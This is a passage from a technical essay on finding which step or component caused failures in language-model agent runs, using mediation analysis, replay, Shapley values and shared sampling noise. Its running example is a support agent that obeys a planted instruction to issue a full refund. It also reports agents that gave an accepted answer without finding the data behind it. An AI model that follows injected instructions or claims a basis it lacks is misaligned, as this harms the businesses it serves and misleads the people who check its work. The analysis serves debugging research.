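| Response generator | −0.589 | 0 | 8 | 492 |

The counts do not depend much on the threshold, and the router still has 469 compensators at 0.20. They vary more with the tasks and the model running the agent. On the 37 airline tasks, the router had 21 compensators, 12 propagators and 4 amplifiers. With Qwen3-32b running the agent, 96% of the router's cases were compensators, and with Llama 4 Scout none were.

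Unlike a replacement test alone, these effects can separate a component's own faults from those it inherits. For the response generator, worlds A and B differ only in the reply, so −0.589 is the change in the reply's own severity term when the generator receives correct input. Substituting the reference reply also removed 0.589. On average, the judge therefore found no fault in the replies that gpt-4o-mini wrote from correct input, and the generator inherited all of its errors. This is surprising for a small model, so a developer should read some of those replies before relying on the result.

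The router's figures are almost as close. F falls by 1.014 when the router runs on clean input and by 1.018 when the reference replaces its output. This suggests that most of the router's errors also came from its input, although it ranked first in the replacement test. But if the router needed only a correct plan, replacing the planner's output should have lowered F by at least 1.014, and it lowered F by only 0.817. This could be because the router reads both the plan and the rewrite and needs both to be correct.

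The planner's figures suggest a similar gap in the diagram of the pipeline. The rewriter is the only component before the planner, so the planner's world A is the run in which the rewriter's output was replaced, which lowered F by 0.357. If the planner carried −0.693 of that change, the direct effect must have been +0.336, meaning that a reference rewrite combined with the old plan produced a higher F than the original failed run. In a strict chain, the later components would behave as before and F could only fall, as it did by 1.20 in the lamp case.

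Yoon and Kim attribute non-zero direct effects to context that the prompts share and to mismatches between an old output and its new surroundings. In both cases, a later component or the judge must have had access to something besides the plan. World B is therefore also useful for checking how the pipeline's components are connected. If an upstream change still affects later outputs after the developer freezes the component that supposedly carries its effect, the pipeline diagram is missing an arrow.

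### What a compensator does

In their main text, Yoon and Kim describe a compensator as a case where later components absorb noise from upstream, but in the appendix they write that the component "tracks upstream quality". These claims are in some ways opposite, because a component that absorbs noise produces good output even from bad input, whereas one that tracks quality produces good or bad output depending on its input.

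The measurement supports the tracking claim. The lamp planner counts as a compensator because its indirect effect is strongly negative, although it passed the fault on by turning a bad rewrite into a bad plan. If it had instead inferred from the bad rewrite that the customer wanted to keep one lamp, its old plan would have been as good as its new one. The difference between worlds A and B would then have been about zero, and the case would have counted as a propagator even though the planner had compensated for the bad rewrite.

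Some of the paper's best examples of absorption are planner cases labelled "amplifier". In one, a customer asked to cancel one order and change the address on another. The planner classified the message as a request to modify an order, but the router still chose the cancellation tool, and the reply confirmed the cancellation. The amplifier label also needs some caution because a single severity grade rising from 0.1 to 0.7 is enough to produce an indirect effect of +1.099, the logarithm of 3. Two of the three examples have exactly this value.

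Yoon and Kim use the router's share of compensators to measure how far components have adapted to each other's errors. But if the "compensator" label means tracking, a high share is instead a sign that the router's errors come from upstream, which would be a simpler explanation for why correcting the router's own prompt did not help.

### What has to be true for the numbers to mean this

Statisticians usually have to estimate direct and indirect effects without re-running anything, and they need strong assumptions to do so. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four. Once the analyst has accounted for the measured background variables, there must be no remaining common cause

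- of the treatment and the outcome,
- of the mediator and the outcome,
- or of the treatment and the mediator.

The fourth assumption is that Y(x, m) is independent of M(x*), where x and x* can be different treatments. For the help desk, how well the answering model would do with good passages and a given ranking must be unrelated to how the reranker would have sorted bad passages. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because no single run contains both events.

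The help desk's logs would probably violate the first three assumptions. Vague questions, for example, make retrieval, ranking and answering all harder. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising only the treatment cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a trial where every patient receives both treatments in turn. Randomising the mediator as well satisfies the first three assumptions, but Pearl points out that no experimental design can guarantee the fourth.

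Some statisticians reject natural effects for this reason. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, construct an example in which a model correctly predicts every experiment on its variables but gives the wrong natural direct effect. They also show that if the analyst adds variables to the model that separate the treatment's routes, an ordinary experiment can measure the natural direct effect.

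The extra variables are easy to find in a pipeline, though such an experiment may be hard to imagine in medicine. The reranker and the answering model each receive their own copy of the passages. The two copies are normally identical, but the developer can send the bad passages to the reranker and the good ones to the answering model. The success rate in this experiment equals E[Y(1, M(0))], provided the two models' random draws are independent.

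Re-execution therefore satisfies the first three assumptions by design, because the developer sets both the passages and the ranking. It also removes much of the need for the fourth, since the frozen ranking is the one the reranker actually produced in that case. Only the requirement about random draws remains, and components that share a source of noise can violate it.

Suppose both models run on a server that is busy half the time. With bad passages, the reranker sorts well when the server is quiet and poorly when it is busy. With good passages, the answering model fails only if the ranking is poor and the server is busy. Within a single case, the server is in the same state for both models, so E[Y(1, M(0))] is 0.50. But if the developer freezes rankings recorded on Monday and re-runs the answering model on Tuesday, the server's state during each re-run is unrelated to its state when the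 ranking was recorded. Only a quarter of the re-runs then combine a poor ranking with a busy server, so the estimate is 0.75.

Shared context causes a related problem. Many agents maintain running notes, which a language model might update after retrieval, and both the reranker and the answering model then read them. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) restates a proof that, in most settings, analysts cannot estimate average natural effects if the treatment changes a variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness because the calculation needs two incompatible values for it. Here, the ranking would have to reflect notes written after bad retrieval, while the answering model would have to read notes written after good retrieval.

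A pipeline can supply both sets of notes. If the notes follow mechanically from the passages, freezing the old ranking and updating the notes gives the right answer. If a language model writes them, the new notes also differ from the old ones by chance, and the old ranking still reflects the old notes' chance wording. The developer has the same problem as with the busy server, unless the re-run can reproduce the original random draws.

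Another solution is to measure an average effect instead of the effect in one recorded case. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes the natural direct effect as the effect of changing the treatment while the mediator is still drawn at random from its usual distribution. For the help desk, the developer would rerun the reranker on the bad passages each time and pair the new ranking with the good passages. Because this averages over typical rankings, the old and new random draws do not need to match.

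Naimi (2014) questions whether natural effects are worth the effort and suggests that controlled direct effects may serve public health better. Controlled direct effects may also be better for a developer who has already decided to hold a component's output constant, say by always routing refund requests to a human. But when the output is free text, the developer could hold it at countless values, and the recorded output is often the only obvious choice.

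### Effects that pass through other agents

Freezing is harder when agents take turns, because each agent's later actions depend on what the others did before. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a simulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can override it. Suppose treatment fails, and the simulation shows that a different recommendation would probably have saved the patient. That recommendation may have been medically better, or it may have been worse and helped only because the clinician would have overridden it.

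One way to isolate the clinician's part is to keep the AI's actions as recorded and let only the clinician see the alternative recommendation. This fails for a clinician who ignores the AI and looks only at the patient. The patient still receives the original treatment, so neither the patient's condition nor the clinician's decisions change. The measured effect is always zero, even if the alternative treatment would have changed the patient's condition and, through it, everything the clinician did later.

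Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these effects with three runs instead of two. The recorded run is the baseline. In a changed run, the AI makes the alternative recommendation and everybody responds. In a hybrid run, the AI keeps its original actions throughout, but the clinician takes the actions from the changed run. The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the hybrid and recorded runs.

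The experiment examined 9,197 alternative actions, each of which would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8 in a case that had failed. Much of this gain often passed through the other agent. Even with the clinician's trust in the AI set fairly high, at 0.6 out of 1, nearly 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. This effect dropped to zero, as it should, when the clinician accepted every recommendation. A measure based on particular paths through the causal diagram remained positive even then.

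The hybrid run depends heavily on assumptions about noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even experimental data cannot determine an agent-specific effect if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. They therefore assume that the possible values of each variable have an order, and that a larger random draw never leads to a lower value. In a simpler test where they knew the true model, choosing the wrong order could cause large errors, although the sepsis results changed little under five other random orders. In software, the assumption holds by construction for each word choice if the program draws a random number and goes down a fixed list of words until the cumulative probability reaches that number. The developer can also save the number for the re-run, but hosted models rarely offer this much control.

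A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the total effect into one part that passes through the agents' later actions and another that passes through the state of the environment. As in the help desk example, the two parts add up exactly to the total only if one is measured in reverse, from the changed action back to the original. In one sepsis case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have raised the chance of success by 0.82. Of this, 0.374 came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the patient's condition.

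The separate effects of the clinician and the AI often do not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The follow-up therefore divides the joint effect between them using the Shapley value, a game theory rule that averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join.

This rule can give surprising results for a pipeline with a planner. In another experiment, a language model planner told two simulated actors which objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of the pink one, the planner sent it to the green delivery point. The rule still gave the planner a score of zero and gave the actor the whole effect that passed through agents. This is because the planner cannot move anything itself, and the calculation fixes the actor's movements separately from the instructions that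 led to them. The scores are a reasonable account of which agent acted on the environment, but to find out whether the new instruction was useful, a developer would need to repeat the planner's old instruction and let the actor respond to it.

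## Re-running an agent from a chosen step

In the pipelines discussed so far, the components run in a fixed order. Many agents work in a loop instead. A language model chooses an action, a tool carries it out and returns an observation, and the model reads it before choosing again, sometimes for more than a hundred steps. The same model makes every choice, so comparing components doesn't locate the fault. Reference outputs are also hard to write, because the right action at step 30 depends on the previous 29 steps.

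A developer can still intervene on a single step by restoring the state before step t, changing something there and letting the agent continue to the end. Because the model's output is partly random, the developer repeats the continuation k times and reports how often it succeeds.

### Five ways to change a step

Shah describes each step as a state (the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and message history), the action the agent takes based on that state, and the observation it gets back. Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, has five operations for changing a step. The table shows them applied to the support agent that obeyed a planted instruction to issue a full refund.

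| Operation | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| do_action | The agent's action | Make the agent refuse the refund |
| do_observation | What the tool returned | Make the order lookup show an earlier refund |
| do_context | The message history | Delete the planted instruction |
| do_policy | The model, from this step onwards | Let a different model finish the run |
| do_resample | Nothing, except that the same model chooses again | Let the agent decide about the refund a second time |

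The first four operations each test a specific idea about what went wrong. For example, if deleting the planted instruction stops the refunds, the instruction was causing them. Resampling requires no such idea and no correct action, so Shah uses it to search a whole run for the responsible step. For each step, the software keeps all earlier actions as recorded, draws that step's action again and continues the run K times. The step's effect is the difference between the share of bad outcomes in these continuations and the outcome of the recorded run, reported with a confidence interval.

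### Why harmless early steps seem to matter

Suppose the refund run has three steps. The agent looks up the order, decides whether to obey the planted instruction, and acts on its decision. It obeys half the time, and it obeyed in the recorded run.

If we redraw only the last step, every continuation still ends in a refund. If we redraw the decision, half the continuations end well. Half also end well if we redraw the order lookup, because the agent then has to make the decision again. The effect of the lookup is therefore as large as that of the decision, even though the lookup had nothing to do with the failure.

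Shah chooses the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In this example, the rule correctly picks the decision. Shah also tested it on a synthetic three-step model in which only the middle step mattered. The method picked that step and found no significant effect after it. This confirms that the method works as designed, but Shah validated it only on synthetic models, and real runs are longer and less tidy.

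For example, an agent may sometimes notice its own mistake and ask a human for confirmation. If redrawing the last step led to this in one run out of ten, the effect would be clear with enough continuations, and the rule would choose the last step. The point of commitment is the agent's last chance to escape the failure, and that chance may come well after the error that caused the failure.

Resampling also misses errors that the agent makes every time. If the agent always obeyed the planted instruction, resampling any step would change nothing, and the search would find no cause. Forcing a refusal or deleting the instruction would still reveal a cause. A second estimator in Shah's software, based on the Shapley value, handles failures that occur only when two steps go wrong together.

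To deal with harmless early steps more directly, the developer can run a second set of continuations as a control, keeping the original action at the chosen step and redrawing only what follows. Half of the continuations succeed whether the developer redraws the order lookup or keeps it, so the lookup's effect is zero. When the developer redraws the decision, half succeed, compared with none when the developer keeps it, so the decision's effect is 50 percentage points.

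### How often agents recover by themselves

A control matters even more when someone claims to have repaired a run. An agent that failed once might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and then almost any change would seem to work.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outcomes vary between attempts. The researchers gave 200 web tasks to agent teams built with three software frameworks and collected 536 failed runs. They then restarted each failed run from the beginning three times. The same failure recurred in 68% of attempts, but it recurred in all three attempts for only 41% of the runs, even at a sampling temperature of zero.

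The SymTrace software can also restart a run partway through. It feeds the recorded model and tool responses back to the agents until they reach the chosen step, then lets them continue live. Restarting at the step that human annotators marked as faulty reproduced the failure in 81% of attempts. The advantage over a full restart was about 10 percentage points when the software reused two or three recorded events, and 26 points when it reused nine or more.

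Successful runs were even less stable. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with nothing changed, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A developer who had made a harmless change before those repeats could easily have concluded that the change broke the system.

The researchers then compared several ways of repairing the 536 failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
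|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Restart with advice from a critic model | 3 | 3.7% |
| Restart after the agents reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Restart with no guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Intervene at a step with visible symptoms | 1 | 20.2% |

Restarting with advice did no better than restarting without it, so there is little reason to credit the advice for the successes that followed it. An accepted answer also doesn't always mean that the agents fixed the problem. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents didn't find the weather records in any attempt, but after one restart without advice they gave the accepted answer, 30%, and said they had based it on general historical patterns.

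The last method in the table uses a model judge to find a suspicious step, such as one where an agent repeats itself or contradicts its plan, and adds an instruction to match the symptom. It does better than restarting from a random step, so restarting partway through isn't enough to explain the result. But the method changes both the restart step and the instruction, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects or include a control that restarts from the same suspicious step without the instruction.

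In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) included such a control. They studied local errors, such as a failed tool call or a wrong inference, that a model judge had found in both successful and failed runs. For each error, they continued the run once with the original step and once after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had corrected it. They did this for 50 failed and 50 successful runs in each of seven combinations of agent system and benchmark.

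| System and benchmark | Failures rescued, step kept | Failures rescued, step corrected | Successes preserved, step kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge (MMLU) | 1.0% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| MathChat, general knowledge (MMLU) | 1.0% | 42.0% | 100.0% |
| ChatDev, general knowledge (MMLU) | 8.0% | 35.8% | 96.3% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 28.0% | 51.0% | 82.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% | 89.3% |
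| Magentic-One, assistant tasks (GAIA) | 2.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| MrlX, web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 9.5% | 5.8% | 40.2% |

Corrections rescued 47% of MetaGPT's failures and 49% of MathChat's failures on school mathematics, but 42% of the MathChat failures also disappeared when the researchers re-ran them without changes. The correction therefore added only 7 percentage points for MathChat (95% confidence interval −3 to 18), compared with 46 for MetaGPT.

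The last column shows the opposite problem. Magentic-One and MrlX lost about 60% of their successes when restarted with the original step, so anyone testing a correction on successful runs without a control would wrongly attribute most of those losses to the correction.

This control can't show how much of a gain comes from extra help that the correcting model put into the replacement text.

### Scoring a diagnosis with a placebo

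Canale and Soulis turned the same comparison into a way of scoring models that diagnose failed runs. The diagnosing model reads a complete run from their simulated retailer. It knows that the run failed but not why, and must name one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's own original action, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo. The difference in success rates is the causal repair score:

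causal repair(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y(t, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the original action at step t, a′ is the replacement, Y is 1 for a successful continuation and 0 for a failed one, and k is 5. The placebo accounts for the agent's chance of recovering from step t and for any effect of restarting.

The researchers also considered a run only if the agent failed the same task in at least two of three fresh attempts. They then replayed the agent's own action at its first irreversible step, such as a refund or an e-mail, and kept the failure only if at most one of the five continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps and had an average placebo success rate of 3.5% at the first irreversible step.

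Yet when Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. The rate is probably higher because many of the random steps came before the mistake, so the agent had another chance to avoid it. This is the same problem as with the harmless order lookup, and it occurred even though they had selected failures that were persistent.

They tested 13 models, whose scores ranged from +32.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for xAI's Grok 4.7. The models' ranking means little because none of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs a second time, its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but its scores for individual runs changed by 21 points on average.

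Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures, perhaps because some of these contained several independent mistakes and a diagnosis could change only one action. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could blame any step, but +28.1 when the researchers made it always blame the last one.

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise the runs live. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once and did not know how the run would end. On the 62 failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions gained 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. It often intervened early, and 81% of its live interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order. The agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed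 no significant difference between live supervision and later diagnosis.

### One run in detail

A 44-step run shows what the placebo adds. The shop owed a customer compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued several refunds, the last of them €2.66 at step 42, e-mailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The automatic check compares every refund to the cent, and the only fault it reported was a missing or incomplete e-mail, so the refunds were correct.

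| Step | Replacement action | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A different e-mail (Grok 4.7 and six other models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order (two Claude models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |

The new e-mail fixed the run. The change at step 42 made a correct refund wrong, and the agent could not reverse it, so every continuation failed. When the agent repeated its original refund at step 42, it had to write the e-mail again, and it wrote a good one three times out of five. Without this placebo, a developer who had made some harmless change at step 42 would have seen a success rate of 60% and probably concluded that the change worked.

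Replaying the original action at step 42 is equivalent to redrawing step 43, because both keep every step through the refund and discard the rest, so we can apply Shah's method to these numbers. Redrawing the e-mail rescued three runs in five. Redrawing only the final step rescued one in five, presumably because the agent sent another e-mail before finishing. If that last rate persisted over more continuations, the point-of-commitment rule would select step 44, where the agent declared the task complete, even though the fault was in the e-mail.

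With only five continuations, results can easily differ by chance. If a replacement and the original action were equally good, six successes between them would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 5% of the time, and three successes would split 3 to 0 about 17% of the time. In this run, other evidence makes chance a less likely explanation. Nine models rewrote the e-mail, and 43 of their 45 continuations succeeded. The change at step 42 had to fail because of the check on refund amounts.

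### From an average to a single run

All these tests compare averages over fresh random draws. That is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know whether a change will help future runs, since those will have fresh draws too. The comparison doesn't give the single-case counterfactual, in which the random draws in later steps also stay the same.

The distinction matters whenever a change can do harm. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), a study of recovery methods for agents, shows that the average effect of a recovery attempt equals the share of runs it rescues minus the share it harms. As in Pearl's drug trial, fresh draws reveal only this average effect, not the two shares, because no continuation with the change has a matching one without it.

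To match them, the developer has to reuse the random draws. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate program called the sampler picks one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler based on what statisticians call the Gumbel-max construction. It draws a random number Uₜ for each token t from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability pₜ and picks the highest total:

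next token = argmaxₜ (log pₜ + Uₜ)

This gives every token exactly the probability the model assigned to it. Once the noise is fixed, nothing random remains, so the developer can change an earlier part of the text and see what the model would have written with the same noise.

In an invented example, a router chooses between three tools, each named by a single token. The developer then corrects the plan, which changes the probabilities:

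| Tool | Original probability | Noise | Original total | New probability | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.30 | 0.1 | −1.10 | 0.05 | −2.90 |
| Change items | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Cancel order | 0.40 | 0.2 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.43 |

The router chooses "change items" both times. With this construction, the choice can switch to another tool only if that tool's probability rises by a larger factor than the original choice's, a property Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability. Here the probability of "change items" rose by a factor of 1.4 and that of "cancel order" by 1.33.

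In an example with longer text, a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When "blue" was changed to "purple" and the rest was generated with fresh noise, the model thanked the user and asked a question in return. With the original noise, it said purple was the colour of lavender. Across 4,000 edited responses from two models, reusing the noise produced text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

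### What fixed noise can and cannot settle

The answer depends on both the sampler and the model. The sampler described earlier compares one random number with the cumulative probabilities in a fixed list. With a draw of 0.50, the router would choose "change items" under the original probabilities but "cancel order" under the new ones. Both samplers give each tool the same probability, so no experiment with fresh draws could distinguish them, but they give different answers for this run.

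If the pipeline uses a Gumbel-max sampler and saved its noise, re-running it with that noise gives the output the software would have produced after the change. When the noise was not saved, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer noise values that fit the observed words. Many values fit, so the result is a range of possible counterfactuals. The method also assumes that the text came from a Gumbel-max sampler.

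Chatzi and colleagues note that the guarantee of counterfactual stability no longer holds when a system discards unlikely tokens before sampling, as many do. They also cite Haugh and Singal's argument that stability suits only some applications. Even with the guarantee, small edits can have large effects. When Chatzi and colleagues changed the captain's name in a short story from Lyra to Maeve, the first sentences stayed the same, but the ending changed from a lonely voyage to a reunion with a lost love.

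The same token can also mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent sees a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene a lion approaches, and option 2 is to face it. Inferring the noise from the first choice and reusing it in the second scene makes option 2 more likely there, so a cautious agent seems reckless. The same could happen to a router if a change to the pipeline reordered a numbered list of tools.

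Pona and colleagues propose holding the meaning of the action fixed instead, for example whether it was cautious. This also works with hosted models, because it requires only samples of their output. The result depends on which features of the action the user considers important.

In a long agent run, a changed action that is three tokens longer than the original puts a simple list of saved noise values out of step with every later token. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, solve this by labelling each noise value with its turn in the conversation, its line and its position in the line. The continuation can then use the same noise as the original from the next turn onwards, however long the changed action is. They use the method to train agents that search a fixed collection of documents, where the same query always returns the same results.

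Shared noise also keeps us from blaming harmless early steps. If we redraw the order lookup in the refund example but keep the noise for the decision, the agent obeys the planted instruction again and the run still fails, so the lookup has no effect on this run.

To check their method, Surio and colleagues estimated the true effect of each of 1,036 decisions from 128 continuations. When the effect was non-negligible, comparing one original run with one changed run got its direction wrong in 20.4% of cases with independent noise, 14.8% with one random seed for the whole run, and 6.9% with labelled noise. Shared and independent noise give the same average effect over many comparisons, but shared noise requires fewer runs to estimate it.

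The gain can be far larger when a simulator controls all the randomness. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) found that independent draws for the spread of the fire made the variance of an action's estimated effect 934 times larger than shared draws did, in a test on 32 saved moments. For language model agents, the benefit shrinks as the two runs diverge. In Surio and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between paired outcomes was 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect and 0.21 for those with the largest. Their agents made at most eight searches, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain in a run of 66 steps. Shah considered shared noise for Causal Agent Replay but left it for later because the contexts of the two runs can become very different.

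An agent may also act on a system whose randomness nobody recorded. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that configures a mobile phone network from an operator's written request. They know the language model's noise but not the changing radio signals and data traffic. They train a neural network to infer, from the recorded performance, which random conditions in a simplified simulator best explain it. They then run the simulator under those conditions with the action the agent would have taken on a different request.

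The "real" network in their experiment was itself a detailed simulation, so they could check the results by running it again with the original random seed. For this question about a single episode, the simplified simulator with the inferred conditions was more accurate than the detailed simulation with fresh random conditions. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data throughput was 0.15 for the simplified simulator and 0.28 for the detailed simulation.

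## Failures with more than one cause

The tests described so far change one component or step and leave the others unchanged. When two errors combine to produce a failure, these tests can overstate the importance of each error or miss both.

Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a run, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent makes it afresh. Both went wrong in the recorded run. A developer can redraw one decision or both and see how often the run still fails, which depends on how the errors combine:

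| Decisions kept as recorded | Failure rate if failure needs both errors | Failure rate if either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.3 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.51 |

If a failure requires both errors, redrawing either decision alone lowers the failure rate by 0.7. These two effects sum to 1.4, but redrawing both decisions lowers the rate by only 0.91. Fixing either error prevents the failure, so the sum double-counts the cases in which both redraws fix their errors.

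If either error alone is enough to cause the failure, redrawing only one decision has zero effect on the failure rate, but redrawing both lowers it by 0.49. A developer who tested the decisions one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

The single-step search in Shah's Causal Agent Replay redraws the chosen step and everything after it, which creates a further problem when either error alone is enough to cause the failure. The earlier decision gets an effect of 0.49 and the later one gets zero, so the point-of-commitment rule selects the earlier decision. If the agent had made the same two decisions in the opposite order, the rule would have selected the other one.

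*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a payment system in which lost, delayed or reordered messages mislead an agent and cost a merchant money. In 27.8% of the episodes where the merchant lost money this way, the effects of repairing each message separately did not add up to the effect of repairing them all. In 5.6%, repairing any one message alone had no effect. The agents were simple fixed programs, not language models, and the percentages depend on how the simulator generates faults.

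Teams of agents can also contain deliberate redundancy. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests an extreme case by giving every agent an identical clone. It finds that scores based on removing one agent at a time collapse, because removing an agent has no effect when its clone can do the same work.

Even a single step can affect the outcome and still have a total effect of zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) simulates a retrieval step that affects the outcome both directly and through a later tool call. The tool call normally goes the same way as the retrieval, but in about one run in ten it goes the opposite way. In those runs, changing the retrieval while keeping the later random draws moves the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions. The total effect is then exactly zero, although the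 direct effect, measured with the tool call frozen, is 0.25.

### Dividing the effect with the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper on how to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. Here the players are the steps of the run. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the developer keeps the steps in the set S as recorded and redraws all the others. The credit of step i in a run of n steps is then

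φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum covers every set S that contains i, and |S| is the number of steps in S. In other words, the developer starts with every step redrawn, restores the recorded steps one by one in a random order, and notes how much the failure rate rises when step i returns. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

Two decisions can be restored in two orders. If failure needs both errors, restoring a decision first raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.3, and restoring it second raises the rate from 0.3 to 1. Each decision's credit is the average of these increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. If either error is enough, restoring a decision first raises the rate from 0.51 to 1 and restoring it second adds nothing, so each decision gets 0.245. The credits now sum to the correct totals, 0.91 in the first case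 and 0.49 in the second.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit among players that satisfies three conditions: the credits sum to the total, and a player who never adds anything gets none; relabelling the players does not change what each one gets; and each player's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's credits in the two games.

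Shah tested the method on a synthetic model in which failure required errors at both of two steps and a third step was harmless. The software estimated credits of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the third. The total was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91.

An exact calculation needs a failure rate for every possible set of steps. Ten steps give 1,024 sets, and 66 steps, the average length of the failures in Canale and Soulis's benchmark, give about 7 × 10¹⁹. Shah therefore samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse, so that a step restored early in one order is restored late in the other. When the same set comes up again, the software makes a new estimate of its failure rate, because reusing the old one would hide its sampling error and make the results look more certain than they are. Shah also avoids the common shortcut of stopping partway through an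 order, which could skip a decisive late step.

This still takes a lot of computation. For a ten-step run, 50 orders with 20 continuations at each of the 11 stages would take 11,000 continuations. Shah's software has a budget limit and calculates Shapley values only on request.

Some of the required combinations are also unrealistic. If the developer redraws the order lookup but keeps a later refund as recorded, the agent may refund an order it never looked up. Later steps then receive an off-support input, one they would not get in normal operation, and their outputs may be weak evidence about the original failure.

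### An equal split names no repair

Both decisions get equal credit whether failure needs both errors or just one. Correcting one decision is enough if failure needs both errors, but both need correcting if either error alone causes failure. The size of the credit doesn't distinguish these cases either. If failure needed both errors and each decision went wrong 71% of the time, each would again get a credit of about 0.245.

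In one of Sharma's episodes, a customer's payment settled, but the agent never saw the settlement because the message to the payment processor was lost and another message reached the bank feed out of order. The agent escalated the case, which left the merchant $28 worse off. The Shapley value assigns $14 to each message, which understates the value of repairing either one, since either repair alone would have saved the full $28.

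Sharma instead looks for the smallest set of messages that, when repaired together, remove the loss. In a test with 545 planted failures, this search always found the cause. Testing messages one at a time failed in all 70 episodes where either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. The search for the smallest set averaged 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley calculation.

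The test conditions made a perfect score easier to reach, because Sharma checked that the planted faults produced a loss, and the simulator replays every episode exactly. With a language model, the developer would have to re-run each candidate set several times to tell a repair from a chance success. A 66-step run has 2,145 pairs of steps, so even a search limited to pairs could take thousands of re-runs.

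When no single correction fixes the run, *DCFA* (2026) still chooses one decisive step rather than a set, picking the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if correcting one step partly improves the result. But if either of two errors is enough to cause complete failure, correcting any one step changes nothing, and all the steps tie. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead proposes identifying a set of plausible steps, with a reason for each, because one failed run can have several valid explanations.

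### Causes under fixed circumstances

Lawyers and philosophers have long had the same difficulty with the "but-for" test, which counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. If two fires approach a house and the first burns it down, the first fire fails the test because the second would have destroyed the house anyway. Halpern and Pearl use this example in *Causes and Explanations* to motivate a broader definition of actual causation, the question of which events caused a particular outcome. They ask whether the outcome depends on an event under some suitably chosen circumstances, even if it did not under the actual ones.

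Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies the definition. A set of events X is a cause of a failure if it meets three conditions:

- The events in X and the failure both happened.
- For some set W of other variables, changing X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the failure.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

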